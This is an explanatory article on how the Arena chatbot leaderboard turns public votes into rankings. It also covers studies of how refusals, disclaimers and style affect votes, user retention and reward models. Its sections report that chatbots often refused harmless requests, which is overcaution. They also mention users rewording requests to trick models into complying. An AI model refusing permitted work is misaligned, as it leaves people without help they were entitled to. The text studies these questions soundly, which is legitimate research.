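# Refusals, agreeableness and style in public votes on chatbots

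## How do public votes become a chatbot ranking?

The Arena is a website where members of the public compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The company that runs the site turns these votes into a ranking of several hundred models. The site opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

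Most tests of chatbots use a fixed list of questions with known answers. These tests are easy to repeat, but the questions can leak into a model's training data, and nobody can write an answer key for a request such as "help me word this apology". The Arena instead asks the person who wrote the prompt to judge the answers. Developers soon began to cite their Arena rankings, which makes it more important to know what people are voting for. An answer can win because it is correct, or because it is long, neatly laid out, warm or flattering. A chatbot may also lose a vote simply because it declined the request.

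### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. As its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains, a user types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, votes, and then learns the models' names. A user who cannot decide can keep chatting with the same pair. Early data suggest that few do, since conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also had "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for undecided users.

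Voters see the models' names only after voting, so that a company's reputation cannot sway them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after each vote, even within the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that included the name of a model or its maker. Some of the names shown after a vote are aliases for unreleased models that developers are testing.

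A battle can also begin as a chat with one model of the user's choice. In March 2026, the site began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that votes from these battles have counted towards the ranking since 12 May. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding.

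### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena collected its first votes in April 2023. It belonged to LMSys, a research collective with several other projects, until September 2024, when it moved to its own site (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In spring 2025 it became a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). Later that month it shortened its name to Arena.

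Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies that use AI and to the laboratories that build it, so some of the firms it ranks are also its customers. The company promised when it was founded that the leaderboard would favour no provider. It launched the evaluation service in September 2025. By June 2026 sales were running at $100 million a year, more than three times the December rate, as Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

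The number of votes grew from about 240,000 in January 2024 to two million by that October. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes in its text ranking, spread over 427 models. In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes as of June, but that figure includes every kind of vote on the platform, which also ranks models that make images, video and web pages.

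### From votes to scores

A plain win rate, the share of battles won, would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each chatbot one number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^-(a-b))

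When the two strengths are equal, A's probability of winning is one half. As a rises above b, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the weaker model always has some chance of winning. Rearranging the formula shows that a − b is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning, or the log-odds for short. Only differences between strengths matter, so one model's strength can be fixed at zero and the others measured from it.

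Nobody observes the strengths directly, so a computer finds the set of numbers that would have made the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the battles at once, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one. The site favours pairs whose order is still in doubt, and Chiang and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to battles between pairs that the site selects often. They also compute a margin of error for every strength. Under their rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole margin lay above its own, so several models could share a rank. The ranking of November 2026 instead gives each model its own place, in order of score.

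Strengths are small decimals, which the Arena converts to the scale used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The Arena also adds the same constant to every model's score, which puts the whole list above 1,000.

If two models are 50 points apart, the odds that the stronger one wins are e^(50/174), or about 1.33 to 1. It should therefore win 1.33/2.33, or about 57%, of decisive battles, meaning those that do not end in a tie. On 22 November 2026, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527), was about that far ahead of the much cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash (1,476). The leader should win 51% of decisive battles against the second-place model, which was seven points behind. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points below the leader, should still beat it in more than one decisive battle in five.

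These margins are narrow enough that style could affect a model's rank. A habit that raised a model's share of wins in decisive battles from 50% to 52% would add 14 points to its score, and 15 points separate first place from fourth on the November list.

One common way to score ties is to count each as half a win for both sides. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) does this for chess-style ratings. If 30 of 100 battles end in ties, a 57% score means 42 wins and 28 losses, or wins in 60% of the battles that had a winner. The company also includes style features, such as length, in the calculation, so the adjusted score predicts the result between answers that are alike in those features.

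### Who votes, and on what

Voters come to the site for free access to models and are asked to vote while using them. Nobody recruits or pays them. Chiang and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, 90,051 users had cast 243,329 votes, on average fewer than three each. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%. The subjects lean towards the interests of people who work with computers. In November 2026, a third of all text votes, or 3,086,586, fell into Arena's software and IT category (2026).

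Voters also write their own prompts, which keeps the questions fresh but means that the judge often did not know the answer. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may have little to go on except how the reply reads, whereas a person who asks for a limerick can tell whether it is funny. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, which is decent evidence that the votes are more than noise. It is weaker evidence against a shared bias in taste, since experts may also like a tidy answer.

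To test how much careless voting could affect a ranking, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took a public set of 55,000 Arena votes, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random ones. With 10% random, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of real voters are careless. The dataset was also small by present standards, with roughly 1,700 appearances per model compared with some 43,000 in today's text ranking. Purely random votes pull every model towards an equal number of wins and losses, so with enough votes they should leave the order mostly unchanged. But careless people do not vote at random. Someone who skims and picks the longer answer favours models that write at length, and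 collecting more votes of that kind will not remove the bias.

Attentive people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate chatbots' essays on open questions. The students had clear instructions and no time limit, but their agreement was low on every quality they rated.

Users may also differ in how they rank chatbots overall, not just in which single answers they prefer. Using an early public release of Arena conversations from 2023, Gârbacea and colleagues selected the 115 users, of 13,383, who had voted in at least 25 battles. They computed a ranking for each of these users and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 with chess-style ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. The second figure would make the public ranking almost useless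 as a guide for the typical user.

I would not lean on that second figure, a reader might fairly object, and the numbers bear the objection out.

These users each submitted an average of 59 different prompts across 20 models, or about six battles per model. That is too few to learn much about anyone's taste, and it makes the Bradley–Terry calculation unstable, because a model that has won all its battles gets an infinite strength. Chess-style ratings start every model at the same score and move it a little at a time, which reduces the noise. This alone could account for much of the gap between 0.04 and 0.43. The most likely explanation for the 0.43 is still that people differ, but how much they differ remains open.

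When voters' tastes do differ, a single ranking can misrepresent them. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this cycle and would give all three the same score. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) argues against single scores for open-ended tasks on these grounds.

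### Why a winning feature may not be the cause

Voters do not have to say why they chose an answer, so researchers who want to know what voters like measure a feature of the answers, such as length, and check whether answers with more of it win more often. If longer answers win more often, voters may like length. But more capable models may also write longer answers, and voters may have chosen those answers because they were right. Capability would then be a confounder, meaning that it influences both length and votes and produces an association between them even if no voter cares about length.

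The site picks models at random, which is a strength for measuring which model people prefer. But it does not vary length, tone, accuracy and readiness to refuse independently, because each model comes with its own combination of these features. Analysts can add the features they have measured to the regression and compare otherwise similar answers, but unmeasured features can still skew the comparison. A cleaner test would take one answer, change only its layout or tone, and show the versions to different voters at random.

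The new battles that begin in direct chats show the difference. The company found that voters in them favoured the model on the left. If the site assigns sides at random, quality cannot explain this, so position itself must affect votes. The company also found an advantage for models from the same developer as the model the user had been chatting with, but the cause is less clear. The new answer may fit the earlier conversation better, or people who chose that developer's model may like how its models write. The company treated both effects as biases and added a term for each to the Bradley–Terry calculation.

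### The public datasets

Outside researchers depend on the data the platform releases. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish, from July 2025, every vote behind the public leaderboard along with the models' identities, but only a portion of the prompts and answers. Studies of tone or refusals need that text, so most of them use a few releases, which are named after their approximate number of battles.

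The 55k set, which Zhao and colleagues used, covers 64 models and dates from roughly the platform's first year. LMSys released it in spring 2024. The 100k set comes from the summer of 2024, and the 140k set from the spring and summer of 2025. The models changed a good deal between the first set and the last, and the voters probably did too. The refusals in the 55k set usually came from 2023 chatbots, and none of the three sets contains a battle with any of the models that led the ranking in November 2026.

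## How much does refusing cost a model in votes?

An answer that declines the request almost never wins. The fullest evidence comes from Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). Pasch sorted the answers in nearly 50,000 battles by whether the chatbot did the task, hedged or declined, and counted the votes for each group.

Pasch began with 57,477 battles, which fits the size of the 55k set, so the chatbots were probably those of 2023 and early 2024. The study kept only the 49,938 battles (about 86%) that consisted of one prompt and two answers, because in a longer chat a user may reword a refused request or try to trick the model into complying.

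### Refusals and disclaimers

A refusal is ethical when the model declines a task on grounds of safety, law or propriety. In Pasch's example, a user asks how to hack a computer, and the chatbot apologises and says it cannot help. A refusal is technical when the model declines because it lacks the ability or the information. For example, a chatbot asked for the current gold price replies that it has no access to real-time data.

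In a disclaimer, the chatbot states a reservation but still attempts the task. In one ethical disclaimer, a user asked for a betting formula to recover losses, and the chatbot said it did not encourage gambling but then supplied formulas. In a technical disclaimer, the chatbot might say that nobody can be sure of Real Madrid's weekend line-up and then suggest one based on past matches. Everything else counts as an ordinary answer.

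Pasch set rules for borderline answers. A chatbot that will not discuss illegal drugs but offers to talk about legal alternatives has still refused, and a refusal that gives both an ethical and a technical reason counts as ethical. In the hacking example, the reply gives no reason, so the label has to come from the request. "Ethical refusal" therefore covers curt apologies as well as lectures, which matters when explaining why voters disliked ethical refusals.

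Because 100,000 answers were too many to label by hand, Pasch used a classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories. To get examples for it, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which turned up about 6,700 battles, and labelled both answers in 1,750 of them. Pasch used these 3,500 answers to train and test the classifier, which chose the right one of the five types for 88% of the answers held back for testing. Pasch then ran it on the whole dataset.

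One person labelled 3,500 answers. As a check, GPT-4-turbo labelled the same answers, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pasch looked at 50 of the disagreements and judged the human label right in 49, but this review was not independent. The classifier's errors probably make the refusal penalty look smaller than it is, because ordinary answers misclassified as refusals would win about as often as other ordinary answers and so raise the refusals' win rate.

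### Wins, losses and ties

The table gives Pasch's results as percentages. The win, loss and tie columns count every battle; the last column leaves ties out.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 | 52 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 53 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 43 |
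| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 26 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 14 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles, and only 4% of those in which the other chatbot gave an ordinary answer (both figures count ties in the total). Excluding ties, they won about one battle in seven. A model rated about 320 points below its opponent on the Arena's scale would be expected to win about as often.

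The 41% tie rate probably reflects battles in which both chatbots refused and the user had nothing to choose between, rather than voters finding a refusal as good as a real answer. The study's regressions support this reading. Among ethical refusals, facts about the two answers, including whether the opponent also refused, accounted for 42% of the variation in whether a battle ended in a tie, compared with 2% for all battles.

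The size of the penalty depends on how ties are counted. If a tie is worth half a win, ethical refusals scored 28.5% and ordinary answers 51.5%, a gap of 23 percentage points. Without ties, the gap is 38 points. Both methods are valid, but half-credit for ties makes refusals look better, since much of that credit comes from battles in which the opponent also refused.

A draw can also lower a model's rating. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that arena-style systems adjust both models' ratings after a draw. A strong model's rating falls when it draws with a weak one, even if they drew only because both declined to answer.

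Pasch also reports "both are bad" votes together with other ties, so readers can't tell from the table whether a user thought two refusals were equally sensible or equally useless.

### The penalty with the model and length held equal

Chatbots that refuse a lot may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being weaker or writing shorter answers in general. Pasch therefore ran a regression that adjusted for which model gave the answer, the answer's length and how closely its wording matched the prompt. The regression also adjusted for the opposing answer's type, length and closeness to the prompt.

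With those held equal, ethical refusals won 37.5 percentage points less often than ordinary answers, counting ties in the total. They lost 32 points more often and tied 5.5 points more often. Technical refusals won 21 points less often than ordinary answers, lost 16 points more often and tied 5 points more often.

Refusing can lower a model's win rate by 37 points, even though ordinary answers won only 36% of their battles, because the 36% is an average over all prompts, and on most of them the opponent also gave an ordinary answer. Ethical refusals cluster on prompts that other chatbots also tend to refuse, so a model that refuses one of these prompts often misses an easy win against an opponent that refused too. In the same regression, an opponent's ethical refusal raised a model's own win rate by 30 points. The regression is also linear and can predict win rates below zero, so the 37 points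 are better read as an average difference than as an amount to subtract from 36%.

The adjustment for length is debatable. Refusals are usually short, and short answers tend to lose regardless of content. The regression attributes that part of the loss to length, so the 37 points describe a refusal as long as the answer it is compared with. Most refusals are much shorter, and in practice they also lose votes for being short.

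The effect on a model's ranking depends on how often it refuses. If a tie counts as half a win, each ethical refusal lowers the model's expected win rate in that battle by about 35 percentage points. A model that refused 2.7% of prompts, the average in these battles, would have an overall win rate a little under one percentage point lower than an equally good model that never refused, or roughly 6 points of Arena score. A model that refused one prompt in ten would lose about 24 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place in November 2026. These estimates are rough and depend on today's voters reacting as voters did in 2023.

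### Why ethical refusals lose more

Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as an honest admission of a limit, while they may find an ethical refusal evasive or patronising. This is plausible, but another explanation fits the votes equally well.

An ethical refusal could lose more often than an admission of inability simply because the competing answer is better, even if voters don't resent the refusal. When one chatbot says that it cannot look up the gold price, its rival often cannot either, and a rival that answers anyway may have to make up a number. The refusal may then be the better answer, or at least a respectable one. When one chatbot declines to write an off-colour joke and the other writes it, the user can see that the request was possible to fulfil.

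The curt apologies make it harder to test whether voters mark refusals down for being "patronising". If they do, refusals that moralise should do worse than refusals that give no reason, but the study did not separate the two. A direct test would keep the prompt and the competing answer fixed and change only the reason given for refusing.

On the Arena, the person who judges a refusal is the user whose request the chatbot refused. Someone who wanted instructions for picking a lock has good reason to prefer the chatbot that gave them. Their vote is good evidence of what they wanted, but it hardly helps us judge whether the chatbot should have provided it.

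### Which refusals lose less

Among ethical refusals, longer ones and ones closer in meaning to the prompt did better. Pasch measured closeness with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. A refusal that names the request and explains the problem with it scores higher than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which would fit any request.

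Closeness was associated with a small gain in win rate. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was associated with a win rate 1.6 percentage points higher for ethical refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical ones. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of 9 points for ethical refusals and no clear gain for technical ones.

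Nine points would roughly double an ethical refusal's chances, but the refusal would have to be one standard deviation longer. Pasch seems to have calculated that standard deviation across all answers, including essays and long programs. If so, it would be an enormous addition to a two-line apology, and few refusals can have been that long. The margin of error is also wide, about 6 points either way. Some of the long refusals may not have been refusals, because a classifier that is wrong about one answer in eight will sometimes label a disclaimer as a refusal. Disclaimers do at least part of what the user asked, and they tend to be both longer and more popular than refusals.

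Pasch advises developers to avoid stock phrases and to give reasons or alternatives. The votes are consistent with this advice but don't establish the cause. A chatbot may write more when a request is borderline, and users may be more forgiving of a refusal in those cases, however it is worded.

### How much of the penalty is for needless refusing?

The chatbots of 2023 had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. To test whether voters were punishing those refusals in particular, Pasch ran every prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which automatically flags text about violence, hate, crime and similar subjects. The tool flagged 796 prompts and passed the other 1,859 (70%), including requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat in video games.

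Voters were somewhat kinder to a refusal when the request looked dangerous. Refusals won 11% of all battles, including ties, on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged prompts. Without ties, they won about one in five on flagged prompts and one in nine on unflagged prompts.

This difference is small compared with the overall penalty for refusing. If every ethical refusal had done as well as those on flagged prompts, the overall win rate would have been 11% instead of 8%, still 25 points below that of ordinary answers. Some of the difference may also come from the opponents' responses rather than voters' tolerance. Battles over flagged prompts ended in ties more often (45% versus 38%), which suggests that the opponent refused more often too. A refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against a full answer, and these figures do not adjust for the opponent.

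Unflagged prompts still account for about three-quarters of the battles that ethical refusals lost, because most of the refusals were to those prompts. A chatbot that stopped refusing them could recover many of the lost votes without becoming more willing to help with prompts the filter flags.

The filter is a crude guide to how many of those refusals were needless. It can pass a request for help with a fraud if the wording is calm, and it can flag a scene from a crime novel. Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by subject. Refusals won 15% to 17% of the time on illegal activity and hate, and 5% on sexual and violent content. These numbers deserve little weight. The hate category has 41 prompts, so its 17% is about seven wins. The table also seems to contain a copying error, because the rows for sexual and violent content match in every percentage although one covers 42 prompts and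 the other 234, and two rows on illegal activity match in the same way.

### Doing the task with a caveat

Disclaimers hurt a chatbot much less than refusals did. Answers with ethical disclaimers won 38% of their battles, counting ties in the total, which was slightly more than ordinary answers won. That comparison makes disclaimers look better than they are, because a prompt that leads one chatbot to add a disclaimer often leads the other to refuse, and refusals are easy to beat. Against ordinary answers, ethical disclaimers won 27% of battles and technical disclaimers won 25%.

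In the regression, an ethical disclaimer lowered the win rate by 7 percentage points and a technical one by 10. Voicing an ethical concern and then helping therefore lowered it about a fifth as much as refusing outright. Voters seem to have minded the missing answer far more than the stated concern, which counts against the idea that moralising alone explains the penalty. But the estimate for ethical disclaimers is the least certain of these. They made up 2.9% of the hand-labelled answers, or about 100 examples, and only about 20 of those would have been used to test the classifier.

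For a developer, the comparison doesn't apply to every request. A chatbot can provide a betting formula with a warning, but adding a warning to instructions for a weapon would not make them safe.

### The same answers with AI judges

Developers often use one chatbot to grade another's answers in testing and training. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same battles to two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal in 31% of battles and Llama in 27%, while users had picked it in 8%. All three percentages are shares of all battles, including ties.

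Part of that contrast comes from ties, which the AI judges declared much less often than users did. Leaving ties out narrows the gap, but it remains wide: ethical refusals won 38% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 32% with Llama and 14% with users. Technical refusals won at similar rates with all three, at 31%, 27% and 26% of the time.

Users were harder on ethical refusals than on technical ones, but in Pasch's regressions both AI judges were harder on technical refusals. Users and AI judges saw the same answers, so the ethical penalty must depend partly on who is judging. Pasch's explanation is that developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, which leads them to favour the same behaviour in other chatbots. Pasch had no access to the training, so this remains a guess. The difference may also arise partly because the users wanted the answers and the AI judges had no use for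 them.

Training a model on Arena votes would teach it that refusing is nearly always a mistake, while training it on GPT-4o's verdicts would discourage refusals less. Neither the votes nor the verdicts show how often a chatbot ought to refuse, and Pasch takes no position on that.

### Refusals and market share

If refusing loses votes, a company with strict rules should lose some users to rivals with looser ones. The economists Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) studied this with LMArena data in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a London School of Economics paper. They estimated a discrete-choice model, a standard tool for inferring what people value from their choices. It assumes that each option has a value to the person choosing, plus a random element, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. The Bradley–Terry model is a simple case of it.

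The economists' version of the model has two parts. The first covers whether a user makes a safe or a risky request, and the second covers which chatbot gives that user the best answer, given that it may refuse. After estimating both parts, the economists can change the refusal policies in the model and calculate how users would divide among the chatbots.

They found that proprietary chatbots gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more often. This fits Pasch's two papers, in which the estimated penalty for an ethical refusal was 32 percentage points before adjusting for the model that gave the answer and 37 after. If stronger chatbots refused more, their other strengths would hide some of the penalty before the adjustment, so the estimate would be expected to rise afterward.

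Kireyev and Vitorino also found that strict policies at the leading companies make the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source chatbots can compete for the risky requests. Suppose, for example, that users make 100 requests, 10 of them risky, and that a closed chatbot wins 70% of the requests that both it and an open rival will answer. If only the closed chatbot refuses the risky requests, it gets 63 of the 90 safe ones, and the open one gets the other 27 plus the 10 risky ones. If both followed the same policy, the closed chatbot's share of answered requests would rise from 63% to 70%, whether they answered everything or refused the risky requests.

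This reasoning underlies the paper's main policy result, that a rule imposing uniform moderation could increase market concentration in favour of the proprietary companies. The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much a regulator should worry. Votes also differ from market choices, because Arena users vote without seeing names or prices, whereas people choosing a chatbot for daily use know the brand and may never find out that a rival would have answered the request they saw refused.

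### Newer votes

Nobody appears to have repeated Pasch's analysis on later battles, although the data exist. Ma and colleagues count 135,634 votes on 53 models in the 140k set from LMArena (2025). The set records "both unsatisfactory" separately from an ordinary tie, so a new study could find out what users meant when they declined to choose between two refusals.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) is the closest thing to an update. It also uses a discrete-choice model, with votes from 2024 and 2025, and found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers. A tentative answer is closer to a disclaimer than to a refusal, so the result suggests that hedging still loses votes but doesn't show how many votes a model loses by refusing outright.

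Many chatbots can now search the web, so they no longer have to refuse requests for current information such as the gold price. But they still often refuse for ethical reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted 3,200 replies from recent models by the reasons they gave, and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds. On biology research prompts, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates from about 0.6% to 94.6% across models. Even if the penalty per refusal hasn't changed, some models would therefore lose almost no votes and others a great many, depending on how many such prompts Arena users send.

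## Do people punish refusals outside the leaderboard too?

Arena voters judge refusals of their own requests, often with another chatbot's answer alongside. Users in ordinary chats see no rival answer, and paid annotators may not need the answers they judge. Evidence from those settings therefore helps show how much of the penalty for refusing comes from the Arena itself.

### Seven collections of choices

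*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares seven datasets that record which of two answers won. Its Arena votes come from the 100k and 140k sets, so they are newer than Pasch's. The other datasets include HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant; PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset; and PRISM, in which people discussed contested subjects such as abortion with 21 chatbots. The researchers removed questions with an objectively right answer, because correctness would probably decide those choices.

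Pasch decided in advance to look for refusals, whereas Movva and colleagues used a program to find the features. Like Pasch's measure of closeness, the program represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers. It then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast, such as one answer having emojis and the other having none.

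At this stage a feature is only a number, so the researchers showed a chatbot five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked it to describe the contrast in a few words. Another chatbot then judged 300 new pairs by that description. The researchers kept the description only if its judgements tracked the feature's values more closely than chance would explain.

They then ran a regression of the choices on each feature:

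P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^-(α + βz + γd))

Here z measures how much more of the feature A has than B, d is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates α, β and γ. A positive β means that having more of the feature is associated with winning when the two answers are equally long. The regression leaves out ties. Movva and colleagues caution that a feature associated with winning may not be what moved the voters.

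Of the 22 Arena features with a reliable description, refusing the request had the largest effect. Answers that refused more than their rival had a win rate 31 percentage points lower than answers that refused less, which corresponds to winning about 34.5% of decisive battles instead of 65.5%.

The 31-point drop is milder than Pasch's result, in which ethical refusals won 14% of decisive battles. But the refusal feature was active in 16% of the pairs, while a chatbot that read the pairs found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. Many of the pairs where the feature was active must differ only in how reluctant the answers sound, which would make the measured effect smaller. A separate feature for cautious, noncommittal answers was associated with a win rate 21 points lower.

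The table shows how answering fared against refusing in four of the datasets. The Arena row reverses the sign of the published figure so that the sign means the same thing in all four rows.

| Dataset | What the winning or losing answer did | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gave an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23 |
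| Arena | Answered instead of refusing | +31 | 16 |
| HH-RLHF | Engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27 |

The PRISM figure is probably too high to compare directly with the Arena's. PRISM participants ranked four answers at a time, and the regression used only the best and worst, which exaggerates any difference in quality.

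### Why the preference reverses

Part of the reversal arises because the PRISM and Arena features include refusals of any request, whereas those from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concern only harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, answers that deflected or professed uncertainty had a win rate 14 points lower, the same drop as for answers that helped with violence or crime, so the annotators did not favor evasiveness in general.

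That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Arena feature was strongest where one chatbot refused a request that Movva and colleagues considered toxic. Voters almost always chose the chatbot that complied. The annotators' instructions may account for some of the difference, since Arena voters are given no standard to apply. HH-RLHF was part of a project to make an assistant harmless, so its annotators were probably told to count harm against an answer. The version of PKU-SafeRLHF in the study also combines several attributes of an answer into one verdict.

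The prompts differ too. The four strongest Arena examples printed in the paper are all requests for fiction, most of it sexual or grotesque. One asks for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. A person could reasonably want a chatbot to write that and still want it to refuse to help with a robbery. Some of the voters' preference may be for the material itself. Answers that avoided sexual content had a win rate 14 points lower, and the effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. But a feature described as producing erotic content instead of refusing made almost no difference to the vote (+1 point), so the feature descriptions don't clearly separate liking the material from disliking refusals.

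People can also only express a preference between answers that differ. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, one model wrote four answers to each prompt with deliberately different values. The answers differed in their advice, and the analysis found no feature for refusing. The Arena often pairs models from companies with different policies, which puts a refusal next to an answer that complies.

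No dataset varies these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Instructions and prompts seem most likely to matter, since annotators who marked down evasive answers clearly minded getting them. The HH-RLHF result is also based on a less complete account of preferences, because the features achieved only 30% of a trained model's improvement over chance in predicting them, compared with 93% for Arena votes.

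### Changing 1,000 votes

Developers use choices like these to train reward models, which score answers. They then use the scores to train chatbots, so the voters' dislike of refusals can influence both the scores and the chatbots.

To test a remedy, Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the winner and loser, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best available answer highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

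The reward model trained on the original votes was right on 8.9% of the safety questions. After 1,000 swaps, it was right on 46.2%. The 37% gain in the paper's summary is this rise of 37 percentage points. Accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original's margin of error.

A score so far below chance means the reward model had learned to favour the wrong answer on safety questions. Relatively few votes undid much of that, although the new model still got more than half of these questions wrong. The experiment did not train a chatbot, so it does not show how much safer one would become.

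The swaps also treat refusing as the right response in all 1,000 pairs, including those about lurid fiction. A safety test that rewards refusals would show an improvement even if some of those refusals were unnecessary.

The researchers recalculated the Arena ranking with the same swaps. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to pass Gemini 1.5 Pro. These shifts are larger than the effect of refusing on the original scores, because a swap turns a loss into a win. Dropping the disputed battles would have moved the scores less.

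### The same prompt, refused and answered

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), by one of the two economists behind the market-share study, uses this variation to measure how a refusal affects a conversation.

In one case, users sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt in ten conversations, requesting an episode of a children's series in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once, so chance played a large part in who got the story.

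The conversations come from two public logs, one of chats on the LMSys demonstration site in 2023 and one from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept English prompts that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, and used a chatbot to label each first reply as a refusal or not. The outcome was whether the user sent another message. The quantity of interest is

effect = P(user writes again after the refusal) − P(the same user would have written again after an answer)

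averaged over the conversations in which the model refused. Nobody can observe the second probability for a user who met a refusal, so the method estimates it from users who got an answer to a similar prompt. It describes each prompt by its meaning and its risk score, and gives more weight to answered conversations whose prompts were likely to draw a refusal. As a check, Kireyev also paired near-duplicate prompts directly, and the results usually agreed closely.

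This comes closer to a causal estimate than the Arena studies do, because it holds both the model and the request nearly constant. Results can be badly misleading without a control for the request. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. When similar prompts were compared, the gap shrank to 3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. People who send risky prompts to that model tend to leave early whatever it replies.

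Kireyev studied 15 models, using 19 pairings of a model with a chat log. Thirteen pairings had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, refusing lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The fall was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. A fall of 13.4 points is large, since only 36% to 41% of users who got an answer from the November version wrote again. For GPT-4o, the fall was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for its risky prompts, so the size of the fall can depend on who is using the model and for what.

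The length of the refusal also made some difference. With the November 2023 model, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. That matches the direction of Pasch's finding on length, though the requests that drew long refusals may have differed from those that drew short ones.

People may send another message after a refusal without being satisfied, so a null result does not mean that users were content. GPT-3.5 Turbo users were an estimated 8.2 points more likely to send another message after a refusal, though the margin of error included a fall. Of the messages they sent after refusals, 78% repeated or escalated the request. The study counts these users as having stayed, but on the Arena they would probably have voted against the refusal.

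A factor missing from the description of the prompt could still have influenced both the refusal and what the user did next. In six of the 13 cases, under at least one way of pairing prompts, such a factor would have had to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. In other cases, a weaker factor could have overturned it. Both logs also come from sites that attracted enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model in either log was GPT-4.1 mini.

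### Five ways to respond

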